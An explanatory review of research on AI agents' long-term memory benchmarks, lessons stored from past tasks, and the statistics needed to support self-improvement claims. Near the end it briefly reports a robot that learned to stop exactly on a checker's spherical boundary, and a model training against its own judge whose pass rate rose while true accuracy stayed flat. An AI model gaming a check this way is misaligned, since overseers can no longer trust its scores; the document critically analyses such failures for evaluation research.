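Memory stores help most with remembering, although much of the advantage disappears over three months. The memory systems also lost more points for repeating outdated facts as the histories lengthened, with their average penalty rising from 18.2 after a week to 29.5 after three months, out of a combined 300 for the three tasks. The language models' penalty fell from 32.6 to 17.8 because the longer histories no longer fit in their context windows, so their input contained fewer facts, including outdated ones. The drop is therefore not evidence of better updating.

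Uddin and colleagues also read 75 wrong answers from the best memory systems. Sixteen of the 25 bad recommendations were based on an outdated preference. Incomplete retrieval caused 18 of the 25 remembering errors and all 25 reasoning errors. For example, an assistant can't calculate what remains of a budget if it retrieves only some of the receipts.

We can't tell from the table whether a memory store works better than a good model, because every memory system used GPT-4o-mini to write its answers, and that model is much weaker than GPT-5.2. Truncation also explains some of the language models' failures over three months. It is less likely to explain their low scores after one week, when the history had about 2,500 mostly short turns.

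Newer models have produced broadly similar results. *When Memory Spans Months*, a post by Genies, where several of Memora's authors work, reports spot checks on four such models. With reasoning steps switched on, Claude Fable 5 scored 25.2 for remembering over three months, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 23.7, GPT-5.5 scored 23.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 13.0. GPT-5.5 reached 73.1 on recommending. On the reasoning tasks, every model scored zero at every length, with or without reasoning steps, except Claude Fable 5, which scored 10.0 and 5.0 in two of its six runs.

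These checks used only one of the ten simulated people. If Memora divides its questions evenly among people and tasks, each reasoning score is based on five questions for the one-week and one-month periods and ten for the three-month period. A row of zeros on so few questions suggests a real weakness, but it isn't enough to rank the models.

### The whole history or a selection

A model with the whole history in its context window doesn't depend on a search to find the relevant facts, but it has to pick them out of everything else. LongMemEval measured how much the extra text reduces accuracy. GPT-4o answered 87.0% of questions correctly when given only the chats that contained the evidence, and 60.6% when given the full 115,000-token history. Asking the model to take notes before answering raised the scores to 92.4% and 64.0%, which left the gap about as large.

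Retrieval did better on a history 13 times as long. When software selected ten exchanges from this 1.5-million-token version, GPT-4o answered 72.0% of the questions correctly. The best results came from storing the original exchanges and using short extracted facts to help find them. Keeping only the facts usually lowered accuracy because details were lost, but it helped with questions that combined information from several sessions.

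Retrieving more text can lower a model's score. In Maharana and colleagues' LoCoMo tests, GPT-3.5 scored 41.4 with five short retrieved statements about the speakers and 37.8 with fifty, even though the fifty included the relevant evidence more often. On LongMemEval, GPT-4o kept improving beyond 20,000 retrieved tokens, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, got sharply worse beyond 3,000.

A memory system saves more reading as more questions are asked about the same history. Suppose it reads a 115,000-token history once to build its index, then reads 20,000 retrieved tokens for each question. After ten questions it has read 315,000 tokens, while a model that rereads the whole history each time has read 1.15 million. For a single question, the memory system reads more, at 135,000 tokens against 115,000. Prompt caching narrows the gap by reducing the computation needed to reread the history,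 and a memory system that repeatedly rewrites its notes needs extra computation to do so.

Giving the model the whole history tends to work best when the history is short or the user asks only one question about it. For example, ChatGPT scored 57.7%, while the same model given the full text scored 91.8%. ChatGPT had lost some of the facts before anyone asked for them. Retrieval becomes more attractive as histories grow, and some form of selection is unavoidable once they exceed the context window. Today's models probably read 115,000 tokens better than the 2024 figures indicate, but the one-week Memora scores suggest that a larger window has not solved the problem of keeping track of facts that change.

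### Why published scores disagree

Two companies can both report "accuracy on LoCoMo" but count different questions, because many papers leave out the adversarial ones. According to *LycheeMemory V2* (2026), that reduces the set from 1,986 questions to 1,540. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) omits them because most competing systems don't support them and because they mainly test whether a system can detect an unanswerable question. That is reasonable for a paper about retrieval, but it removes the questions on which a confident, wrong memory does the most damage. A system that gets 80% of the 1,540 questions right and 30% of the other 446 would score 80% without the adversarial questions and 69% with them.

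The remaining questions are also unevenly divided among types. *AMA* (2026) lists 841 that need a single fact, 321 about time, 282 that combine facts and 96 that need outside knowledge. A system good at looking up single facts can therefore do well overall while failing at the rest. All 1,540 questions come from ten conversations, whereas *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) describes LoCoMo as having 50, the number in the benchmark's first version. Conversations in that version averaged about 300 turns and 9,000 tokens, while those in the version that Maharana and colleagues published in August 2024 averaged 600 turns and 16,000 tokens.

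Changing the reader, the model that answers from the retrieved text, can affect a score more than changing the memory. With the same retrieval method on LongMemEval, GPT-4o answered 72.0% of questions correctly, Llama 3.1 70B 68.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 57.2%. A prompt that presented the chats poorly lowered GPT-4o's score by up to 10 points, even when the model received exactly the right chats.

The judging also differs between papers. *Hindsight is 20/20* uses a judge that marks each answer right or wrong. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) reports the average of three runs with GPT-4o-mini as judge, alongside F1. Repeating the judging shows how much the verdicts vary, but it doesn't correct for a judge that is consistently too generous.

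The answer key can be wrong too. When a language model writes the conversations, it may add a detail that the benchmark's builders never recorded, such as a second shopping trip, and a system that remembers it will be marked wrong for giving the correct total. Uddin and colleagues, who acknowledge this risk, had three models check every Memora conversation and had people read 5% of them. Scores are also subject to sampling error. For a system that gets 70% of LongMemEval's 500 questions right, the margin is about 4 points either way, which is larger than many of the differences that would decide a ranking.

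Genies' post summarising *From Recall to Forgetting* conflicts with the paper's own results. The post says that the strongest systems, including the dedicated memory systems, reach only the "low 20s" for remembering over three months. The paper's table gives A-Mem 40.8, LangMem 39.1 and Nemori 33.8, and only the language models without a memory store scored as low as the post describes, from 17.1 to 23.4. A reader of the post alone would conclude that memory stores made no difference to remembering, although the best of them nearly doubled the score. The post also says that almost everything scored zero on reasoning. That matches the post's later spot checks, but the three-month reasoning scores in the original study ranged from 1.0 to 11.0.

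### Recall and later work

A system that answers "vegetarian" when asked about the user's diet may still put chicken in next week's meal plan, when the request doesn't mention diet and the system has to identify it as relevant. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) extends LoCoMo by testing whether replies stay consistent with constraints from earlier in the conversation. In its experiments, recall of isolated facts held up as the dialogues grew longer, but performance on these constraints fell sharply.

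Memora's recommending task also requires a system to apply what it remembers, but a plausible guess can earn points. A system with only a record of a user's general tastes could suggest a suitable film without recalling what the user said last week. In LongMemEval-V2, the reader only has to describe the steps needed to complete a task on a website. No agent then tries the task, so even a perfect score would not show whether the stored records affect how quickly or accurately an agent does the work.

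## Whether stored experience makes later work better

A coding agent that spends an hour finding out why a program won't start could write down the cause and save the hour next time. Recall benchmarks don't test whether such notes help, so researchers give an agent a long series of tasks, let it keep notes between them, and compare its success rate with that of the same agent without notes.

### Attempt, lesson, store, retrieve

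The agent attempts a task, and the harness records its trajectory, meaning everything the agent saw and did. A language model, often the one that runs the agent, reads the trajectory and writes a lesson, which the harness adds to a memory store. When the next task arrives, the harness puts some or all of the stored lessons into the context window. The weights stay frozen throughout, as they do when a system saves a note about a user's diet. Unlike that note, which only has to be true, a lesson has to raise the chance of success on a task the agent hasn't seen yet.

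Agent Workflow Memory, a method from 2025, learns only from successful attempts. The model turns each one into a procedure of two to five steps and leaves out details specific to that attempt. If the task was to find the most active contributor to a software project, the procedure might be to open the project's page, click "Commits", then click "Contributors". The harness checks for duplicates and puts the whole collection of procedures into the context window for every later task.

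In ReasoningBank, also from 2025, the model learns from failures as well as successes and writes more general advice. After each task, it writes up to three items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and one to three sentences of advice. Its instructions forbid it to mention particular websites. Before the next task, software retrieves the items that best match that task.

*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists gains that earlier papers reported on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on websites that include a shop, a forum and a map. Agent Workflow Memory raised the success rate of an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.7% to 36.3%. On 684 of the tasks, ReasoningBank raised the success rate of an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro from 46.7% to 53.9%.

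### Repeating the runs

Nearly all results of this kind came from a single run through the tasks in a single order. Ye and colleagues at Salesforce ran each condition three times with a newer model, GPT-5-mini. They added the benchmarks VisualWebArena, where tasks depend on images, and SCUBA, which covers office work in customer-management software. They also told the model that wrote the lessons whether each attempt had succeeded, whereas the original methods had relied on another model's guess. This change should have favoured memory.

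| Benchmark | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 54.8% | 54.1% | 56.3% |
| VisualWebArena | 54.9% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| SCUBA | 29.7% | 28.0% | 31.1% |

Without any memory, the newer agent already did about as well as the older one had with ReasoningBank. People succeed on 78% of WebArena tasks, so there was still room to improve, but the lessons added little. ReasoningBank's gain on WebArena was 1.5 points, and if memory made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 23% of the time (p = 0.23). After three more runs of each condition, the gain was 1.4 points (p = 0.07). That p-value is still above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, but the result is compatible with a small real benefit.

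A stronger starting model may not fully explain the smaller gain. Ye and colleagues tested ReasoningBank with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same model that had shown the original 7.2-point gain, and the success rate rose 2 points, from 49.0% to 51.0%. They used a different harness and all 812 tasks, so this was not an exact replication.

Success rates on individual sites also changed more than the averages, in both directions. With GPT-5-mini, ReasoningBank raised success on the shopping site from 45.8% to 52.8% but lowered it on the map site from 53.2% to 48.6%, so a test on the shopping site alone would have made the method look clearly successful.

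Memory also tended to make results less predictable. The spread between runs grew in 17 of 24 combinations of method and task group. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst run was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. An agent without memory starts each task afresh, but when an agent has memory, a lucky success on an early task becomes a lesson that affects later attempts, and those attempts produce more lessons.

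The count of 17 is less reliable than it looks. Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, and both methods are compared with the same no-memory runs, so if those runs are unusually similar, both methods can appear to increase the spread. On SCUBA's administrator tasks, the no-memory runs happened to land within 0.6 points of each other, and both methods appear to have increased the spread more than fivefold. The pattern was weaker with other models. ReasoningBank increased the spread in 7 of 12 cases with GPT-OSS-120B and in 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the spread was large with every model, reaching 13.2 points for one group of tasks with GPT-OSS-120B, so one run can't establish a gain of a few points. A full WebArena run with GPT-5-mini costs about $25, so cost is a weak reason to do only one.

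### Easy tasks first

WebArena's tasks are numbered, and researchers usually run them in that order. Ye and colleagues plotted the success rate of the agent without memory over a moving window of 30 tasks. In two of the three sets, the rate began at around 75% and fell below 40% after task 150. The task writers probably started with simple tasks and moved on to harder ones.

This order suits an agent that learns from its own attempts, because the easy tasks fill its memory with records of successes before it reaches the hard ones. Users don't sort their requests by difficulty, so Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks in two ways and reran everything.

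| WebArena order | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 54.1% | 56.3% |
| First shuffle | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| Second shuffle | 49.8% | 50.7% |

In shuffled order, ReasoningBank scored about 4.5 points below the agent with no memory. The other two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, also did worse with shuffled lessons than with none, by 1 and 3.6 points respectively. On VisualWebArena, however, ReasoningBank scored 56.0% and 56.4% in the shuffled orders, slightly above its result in the default order.

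Ye and colleagues compare all three orders with a single no-memory score, 54.8%, which assumes that task order doesn't affect an agent without memory. But some web tasks change the site, for example by posting to a forum, and could make a later task easier or harder unless someone resets the site in between. Running the agent without memory on shuffled tasks would show how much of the loss comes from the lessons.

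### Plausible lessons that don't work

There is more direct evidence that bad lessons cause some of the harm. Ye and colleagues read a sample of ReasoningBank's notes and found advice that sounded sensible but that the agent could not follow. Many notes recommended fetching data through an API, although the agent could only use a browser. Others advised asking the user for confirmation, but no user was there to answer, so the agent could wait until its time ran out.

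In one task, an agent had to say whether a university in Pittsburgh was within an hour's drive of the airport, but the map site failed to load. The agent took the coordinates from the page's URL, calculated the straight-line distance with the haversine formula (which measures distance on a sphere), multiplied it by 1.3 to allow for bends in the road, and answered yes. Because the answer was correct, the memory recorded the calculation as a reliable fallback. The agent then used it on other map tasks instead of the site's route planner. The earlier in a run this lesson entered the memory, the more often the agent retrieved it, which helps explain why runs of the same experiment diverged.

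Faulty marking can also produce a false lesson. In one task, the agent correctly reported that a customer had spent $0.00 on a certain day, but the checking program was looking for "0" and marked the answer wrong. The model then had to explain a failure that hadn't happened, and it wrote a lesson about searching for purchases under other accounts.

Ye and colleagues tried to prevent such lessons by giving the model that wrote them the marking criteria, any error messages from the website, and an instruction to avoid APIs and requests for confirmation. ReasoningBank's score rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second. Ye and colleagues say this recovered 31% of the loss, though the average gain of 2 points is about 44% of the 4.5-point drop below the no-memory agent. The agent still did better without notes. An agent in real use would also rarely have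 the marking criteria.

### Streams of tasks that change

WebArena's tasks vary in difficulty but all come from the same few websites. An agent in use for months may move to new kinds of work, and lessons from the old work may not suit the new. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, built four streams of tasks to test this. Each stream is divided into blocks of 50 tasks. The tasks in a block all come from one group, such as questions about a motor-racing database, and the next block comes from another group. The agent is never told where a block begins or ends.

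Chen and colleagues compared ReasoningBank with two methods that rewrite parts of the harness. GEPA revises a section of the agent's instructions, and Meta-Harness can also edit memory files and control code. All three used Gemini 3.6 Flash. After each block, the researchers froze the harness and tested it on held-out tasks, which the agent never learned from. These tasks came from every group, including groups the agent had already worked on and groups it had not yet reached.

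They describe the results with two terms from research on continual learning. Plasticity is how much the agent gains on a group of tasks during that group's own block. Stability is how well it avoids losses on the groups it isn't working on. For group k, let Bₖ be the accuracy of the starting agent and Aₖ(t) the accuracy after t tasks of the stream. If the group's block ends at task τₖ and the stream ends at task T, then:

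Pₖ = Aₖ(τₖ) − Bₖ

Fₖ = max(0, Aₖ(τₖ) − Aₖ(T))

Sₖ = −(Iₖ + Fₖ)

Pₖ is plasticity, and Fₖ is forgetting, the part of the gain that is lost by the end. Iₖ is interference, the average drop below the starting accuracy on tests run before the group's block begins. Sₖ is stability, and its highest possible value is zero. Averaging Pₖ and Sₖ over the groups gives the stream's plasticity and stability scores.

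Two groups of tasks from the BFCL benchmark show how this works. In BFCL-Miss, the user leaves out something the agent needs, such as the date of a flight it has been asked to book, and the agent should ask for it. In BFCL-Base, the user supplies everything, and the agent should act without asking, because needless questions count against it.

ReasoningBank's agent started at 53.8% accuracy on BFCL-Miss and gained 12.5 points during that block, in which it learned to ask questions. In the test at the end of the block, its accuracy had dropped 1.5 points on BFCL-Base, a group it had not yet worked on. This drop is a case of interference, because the agent's store held only lessons from BFCL-Miss and the harness supplied one of them for every BFCL-Base request.

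The BFCL-Base block then added lessons about acting immediately. Requests in the two groups are worded so similarly that, on average, a request is as close to its best match in the other group as to its best match in its own. By the end of the stream, the harness retrieved a BFCL-Base lesson for 52% of BFCL-Miss requests, and the 12.5-point gain had shrunk to 4.5 points. Chen and colleagues call this retrieval collision. The store still contained every lesson about asking for missing details, but similar wording did not reliably indicate when the agent needed them.

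Over the four streams, all three methods finished with higher average accuracy than the starting agent. The table gives the averages in percentage points.

| Method | Gain at the end | Plasticity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | +3.7 | +6.2 | −4.3 |
| ReasoningBank | +2.5 | +3.3 | −1.9 |
| Meta-Harness | +1.4 | +2.2 | −2.1 |

GEPA learned the most and also lost the most, because every task uses the same instructions. During one stream, it condensed 3,386 characters of database advice to 1,034 when a different kind of work arrived, and a 4-point gain on one of the databases disappeared. ReasoningBank adds lessons without deleting old ones, and it forgot nothing in a stream where the groups of tasks were very different. Meta-Harness looks more stable than it is because it accepts only edits that pass a test. In two streams it rejected at least half of the proposed edits, which left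 fewer changes that could cause losses.

The gains depended heavily on the stream. When the agent moved from one database to another, ReasoningBank gained 0.3 points and the other two methods finished below where they started. These small differences mean little, since the starting agent's accuracy on the motor-racing questions varied between 50.7% and 52.5% across streams. When the tasks switched between the two BFCL groups, all three methods gained 4.5 to 4.8 points.

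Mixing the tasks at random reduced ReasoningBank's gain only slightly in this study, from 2.8 points with the tasks in blocks to 2.3 on the longest stream. It reduced GEPA's gain much more, from 5.8 to 0.9 points. The ReasoningBank result doesn't contradict the WebArena result, because Ye and colleagues counted every task in a run, including the early ones when the store was nearly empty, while Chen and colleagues tested the agent separately after it had collected lessons.

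### Professional work in five steps

*Continual Learning Exam* tests the same question on longer assignments. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments, or levels, in the same job. In one task, a chip-design team uses an old version of a processor core. The agent first lists the bug fixes that version is missing, then measures the effect of one bug, adapts the fix, reviews the chip's security, and writes warnings for customers who have already bought the chip. Later levels draw on earlier results, and the agent has to pass each level to reach the next.

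A separate model checks the work against an average of 27 criteria per level, and the agent must satisfy all of them. This checking model agreed with human markers 97% of the time on individual criteria, but it could still misjudge whole levels. The harness keeps its memory through all 120 tasks while the weights stay fixed. Each of 17 combinations of model and harness took the exam twice, the first time with a single submission per level. In the other run, an agent that failed was told which broad category of requirements it had missed and could submit once more.

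Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 did best, completing 42.2% of the 600 levels with one submission and 47.7% with the retry. It finished all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks. Across the 17 combinations, the median gain from feedback and a retry was 5.3 percentage points.

The exam has no run with memory switched off, so nobody can tell how much of the 47.7% depends on memory. According to its paper, measuring what retained knowledge adds would require a matched run that resets the harness before each task. Even within a task, an agent may succeed at a later level because its earlier files are still in the workspace. A repaired function that stays in a project can similarly look like a remembered correction.

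The 5.3-point gain isn't evidence of learning across sessions either. On a retry, the agent revises the same piece of work shortly after receiving feedback on what kind of thing was wrong with it. Only a new task in a later session would show whether it had retained the lesson. The retry also gives the agent a second chance to succeed by luck, which would help even without feedback.

The exam's structure makes a small improvement look larger. An agent with no memory and a 60% chance of passing any level it reaches completes 27.7% of levels on average, because a failure ends the task. If a retry raises its chance to 65%, it completes 32.8%, a gain of about 5 points even though it carries nothing from one level to the next. Chance can also outweigh the effect of the retry. DeepSeek V4 Pro, in the OpenClaw harness, completed 11.3% of levels with one submission and 10.0% with two.

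The MemoryArena benchmark also makes later work depend on earlier work. According to *Continual Learning Exam*, it uses linked subtasks, written by people, in web navigation, planning around someone's preferences, information search and formal reasoning. An agent can fail a later subtask because it lost information from an earlier one or because the later subtask was hard. Here too, separating the two causes requires comparing the result with a run in which memory is off or one in which the agent is given the missing information.

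### Whether agents follow their lessons

If an agent does better with stored lessons than without them, the content of the lessons may not be the reason. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on four systems that store experience, some as full records of earlier attempts and some as short lessons distilled from them. The team, from Harbin Institute of Technology and Singapore Management University, removed this material, scrambled it, or replaced it with something irrelevant, then checked whether the agent's success rate changed.

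On most tasks, success fell substantially when the researchers removed the full records or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks. Changing the distilled lessons had much less effect, and the agents usually did about as well with corrupted lessons, irrelevant lessons, or strings of meaningless symbols as with the real ones.

ReasoningBank provides a cleaner test because it supplies only distilled lessons. On four groups of WebArena tasks, Zhao and colleagues found that its agent did worse when they removed the lessons entirely, but about as well when they replaced the lessons with irrelevant text or symbols. In some cases, the replacement slightly raised the success rate. They found the same pattern with Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having an extra block of text in the prompt, whatever it contains. WebArena scores vary so much between identical runs that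 small differences between these conditions deserve little weight.

The agent also succeeded at some tasks without lessons but failed at them with lessons. Sometimes a lesson distracted the agent into pursuing a different goal from the user's. At other times the agent assumed that a page had the layout described in the lesson, or stopped before checking its answer. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, distraction accounted for 45% of these failures on the shopping site, and stopping too early accounted for half of those on the map site.

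These failures, like the haversine case, show that agents do act on some lessons, which complicates the claim that they ignore them. If good and bad lessons roughly cancel out, replacing all of them with nonsense would leave the average success rate unchanged, even if individual lessons had strong effects. However, a second measurement does suggest that agents neglect lessons. Zhao and colleagues estimated how much each part of a prompt affects the output and found that distilled lessons consistently had little influence in Qwen3 models. Full records had a moderate influence, and the record of the current task had the most.

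Stored experience sometimes adds nothing. On a set of factual questions that require several steps of reasoning, an agent scored 62% with its stored experience intact and between 63% and 65% after various kinds of tampering with it. Apparently, the model either could answer from what it had learned in training or could not answer at all.

### Where memory has helped

The results for full records suggest that a system should keep more of the original attempt, and a result from Ye and colleagues points the same way. On SCUBA, they also tested Synapse, an older method that shows the agent earlier trajectories as examples. It raised the success rate from 29.7% to 33.2%, more than ReasoningBank or Agent Workflow Memory did, although this result is also based on three runs. However, each full record takes up far more of the context window than a few sentences of advice.

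Letting the agent decide when to consult its memory may also help. Some systems supply lessons once at the start of a task, and others supply them before every action. *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a separate study by the Harbin team, compared both methods with letting the agent request stored experience while it reasons, and with using no stored experience. Requesting it on demand gave the best results in nearly all settings, across four systems and seven models. Agents made more requests on harder tasks, and results got worse when the team withheld the experience at the moments the agents had chosen. The team designed the on-demand method itself, so an independent replication would be useful.

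The clearest positive result comes from a system that tests its lessons before storing them and uses each one only for the kind of task it came from. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 12 rounds of faulty programs to repair. The programs came from nine families, each with its own type of mistake, and some families returned in later rounds. After each round, a model proposed a new instruction of 360 characters. The system then ran the programs the agent had repaired with the old and new instructions, and accepted the new instruction only if it improved results on private tests for the current family and caused at most a very small loss on earlier families.

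Testing instructions was not enough when the agent used one memory for every task. In one comparison, Cheng and colleagues changed only which tasks received an accepted instruction about mistakes at the boundaries of a range, and kept the proposals, the decisions and the agent's outputs the same. The instruction helped with the task family it came from but did harm elsewhere. The agent's average score on hidden tests was 0.775 without any updates, 0.713 when every family received the instruction, and 0.816 when only the original family did.

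They then ran the whole process on 27 streams in random order, using Qwen3-Coder-Next. Agents with separate memories scored 0.055 higher than an agent that never updated and 0.063 higher than one with a single shared memory. The gain held up in random order and against an agent with no memory, the two checks that ReasoningBank had trouble with on WebArena. The system accepted only 63 instructions in 324 rounds, and the hidden tests showed no immediate harm from any of them.

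These were favourable conditions. Running a program gives a fairly dependable sign of whether a repair works, and many kinds of office work have no equivalent. Each family also kept needing the same type of repair, so an instruction never went out of date. And every task carried a label identifying its family, which determined which memory the system used. A user who asks for a flight doesn't attach a label, and in the BFCL tests the wording of the request was not enough to work out which lesson applied.

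## What evidence a claim of self-improvement needs

Cheng and colleagues built a program-repairing agent that kept a new instruction only if it did better on private tests. Many self-improving systems similarly propose a change to their instructions, code, memory or weights, score the changed version, and keep it if the score goes up. Developers can show a chart of rising scores, but how well that chart supports their claim depends on what the claim is.

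### Five claims

Suppose a coding agent revises its own instructions overnight, and its score on 100 practice tasks rises from 50% to 62%. Chen, Zhu and Zheng distinguish five claims its developers might make, each needing different evidence. They call the score that guides choices during revision the development signal, and a separate check of the result an audit. An audit needs held-out tasks that were not used even to choose between versions, and a grader that doesn't share the systematic errors of the one used during revision.

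| Claim | Meaning for the coding agent | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Better product | The morning's agent beats the previous evening's. | Audit both versions with the same budget. |
| Accumulation | The gains built up over the night. | Audit the version kept after each round on one fixed set of tasks. |
| Repeatability | Another night from the same start would also bring a gain. | Run the whole loop at least twice, audit each result and report the spread. |
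| Better improver | The agent has become better at revising agents. | Give the old and new improvers the same starting system and budget, then audit what each produces. |
| Compounding | Improvers are getting better by growing amounts. | Repeat the improver comparison over a stated period and report the total cost. |

A study needs evidence only for the claims it makes. A loop whose improver never changes can satisfy the first three claims, and many useful systems work this way. The claims also don't build on one another. A loop might produce a gain every night without improving at every round, and a later improver might beat an earlier one even if the run as a whole produced no gain.

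Even a claim that the product got better can require more than one comparison. If the developers credit the loop with the gain, they should also test the original agent with the same computing budget, for example by letting it make many attempts and keeping the best. A gain on held-out tasks of the same type may not extend to other work. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) grades gains on five levels by how far they extend beyond the conditions in which the system improved.

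### How a loop can report progress without any

Chen, Zhu and Zheng work out what happens when a loop's proposals are all only as good as the system it started with, so their scores differ only by chance. The loop scores the starting system and then N proposals, keeping a proposal whenever it beats the best score so far.

The first proposal has a 1/2 chance of beating the starting score. The second has to beat two earlier scores, and since any of the three is equally likely to be the highest, its chance is 1/3. In general, proposal number i has a 1/(i + 1) chance of setting a new record. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of accepted changes:

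1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/(N + 1)

For 99 proposals, the sum is 4.2, so the developers would see about four accepted improvements, each with a higher score than the last, and none of them would be real. With 1,000 proposals, they would see 6.5.

The apparent gain grows with the noise in the scores. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the highest of 100 scores (the start plus 99 proposals) is on average 2.51σ above the true value. The starting score is correct on average, so the expected apparent gain is about 2.5σ. For an agent that passes half of its tasks, chance alone gives a score on 100 independent tasks a standard deviation of 5 points, so the expected apparent gain is about 12.5 points, roughly what the coding agent appeared to achieve overnight. On held-out tasks with an unbiased grader, the expected gain would be zero.

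This calculation, known as the null-loop result, assumes that every version has the same true quality and that the errors in their scores are independent and come from the same continuous distribution. Real loops usually violate these assumptions. They tend to reuse one set of tasks, and two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same ones. If the versions differ on only 10 of 100 tasks, the chance variation in the gap between their scores is about 3 points, compared with 7 for independent scores. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the loop would accept nothing. Some loops also require a minimum gain before they accept a change.

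The assumption of equal quality can be too optimistic. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school mathematics problems. Each round produced four rewrites, which the researchers also scored on 600 held-out items. The starting instruction was a single sentence, and the first rewrite often improved it. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites were better than the instruction they would replace, and rewrites lowered performance on average.

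A harmful change can look like an improvement. Suppose a rewrite lowers true accuracy by 3 points, and the measured difference has a standard deviation of 3 points. The rewrite will appear to help about 16% of the time, and in those cases the average measured gain will be 1.6 points.

In a preregistered study, Hu and Tang found that when the loop used 16 items for selection, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. They also found that two established prompt optimisers inflated scores when given 16 validation items, GEPA by up to 26 points and MIPROv2 by up to 7.

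Reusing the same items can also make a loop less likely to accept changes. An instruction that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score, which later proposals have to beat. With 16 items, the measured gains of changes accepted over such an instruction were too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points that Hu and Tang's model predicts for fresh items. They consider this consistent with the inflated score being harder to beat, but their experiment didn't isolate the cause.

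The simplest remedy is to score the starting and final versions on new items. Hu and Tang found that 64 items removed the average bias, though a single estimate could still be off by about 6 points. A null control is more direct. Researchers run the same loop with shuffled feedback or useless proposals and measure how much progress it appears to make.

Other researchers have changed the rule for accepting proposals. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) adapts a statistical method for limiting false discoveries across many tests so that it limits false acceptances across all the rounds of a loop. Fewer false acceptances may not mean a better final system, though, because a strict rule can also reject real improvements. Hu and Tang did not test this method, but in their experiments, neither of two more careful rules beat keeping the highest score over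 a whole run.

### Gains that last and gains that repeat

An audit at the end of a run can establish that the product is better but miss what happened during the run. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite ECG-RSI, a system for interpreting electrocardiograms. Over three rounds, its error rate on the cases that guided the loop fell from 39.6% to 21.3%. On seven outside benchmarks, it gained 13.1 points in the first round, 3.0 in the second and 0.4 in the third, when three of the benchmarks got worse. Most of the improvement on the outside benchmarks came in the first round, which the falling error rate alone would not have revealed.

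An accepted change, like a saved note, can go unused in later versions, so *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls for evidence that a successor both inherits the change and uses it.

A change can also raise the current score but leave the system in a worse position for the next update. *Third Eye* (2026) recommends measuring the gain after each of two successive updates and comparing both results with an unchanged copy. Updating may not beat leaving the system unchanged. In a comparison of 32 runs, a method that chose when to accept updates ended 0.27 percentage points below never updating, with an uncertainty range from 0.80 below to 0.21 above.

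Showing that the gains repeat requires rerunning the whole loop, because a different early proposal could send the run in another direction. Testing one finished agent ten times measures only the noise in that agent's score. Results varied between runs of the WebArena memory agents, and MedForge-RSI, a system for detecting medical deepfakes, often failed to reproduce its best single-run result when its developers changed the random seed. Two successful runs are better evidence than one, but they still give only a rough idea of how often the loop works.

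### Judges that share a bias

Held-out tasks keep lucky scores on particular items from inflating a loop's measured improvement. They don't help if the final grader makes the same mistakes as the grader that guided the loop.

Suppose a language model judges the answers inside the loop and prefers long ones. Answers that are longer but no more accurate win, so the loop keeps the changes that produce them. By the end, this preference adds 10 points to the judge's scores. The developers then give the system new questions but use a judge that shares 60% of the bias, and the held-out score is 6 points too high. Chen, Zhu and Zheng express the general case as:

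expected audited gain = expected true gain + λ × expected change in bias

The bias is the amount by which the loop's judge systematically overrates a system's output. The number λ is the fraction of that bias the final grader shares, from 0 for a grader whose errors are unrelated to the judge's to 1 for the same judge used in the same way. The formula assumes that the final grader's other errors average to zero. More held-out questions would make the score more precise but would not remove the inflation caused by the shared bias.

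Choosing a judge from another company doesn't guarantee a low λ. In one study of a model training against its own judge, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that exactly matched a hidden key stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families and a strict panel of three accepted many of the same wrong answers. To estimate λ, researchers need a reference with unrelated errors, such as tests that run the code, a fixed set of labelled answers, or experts who agree with one another. Essays and research ideas often have no such reference.

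A program can also evaluate results poorly. In the 123-round robotics study mentioned earlier, a program used a spherical boundary to check whether the robot had reached an object, and the robot learned to stop exactly on the boundary's surface.

### When the system and the improver change together

A better improver is harder to demonstrate than a better product, because an improver's results depend on its starting point. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example with two states of a system, A and B, that both score zero, but any improver gains an average of 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. A could be a program that fails every test because it needs a complete redesign, and B a program that fails every test because of a missing bracket.

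During a run, the earlier improver happens to work on A and the later one on B:

| Starting system | Earlier improver | Later improver |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, observed | 0.1, never run |
| B | 0.8, never run | 0.8, observed |

When the gain rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the developers might conclude that the improver has become eight times as good, even though the two improvers are equally effective. Matching the starting scores wouldn't prevent this error, because both systems already start at zero. The opposite error is possible near a perfect score, where there is less left to gain and a better improver may produce smaller gains than its predecessor.

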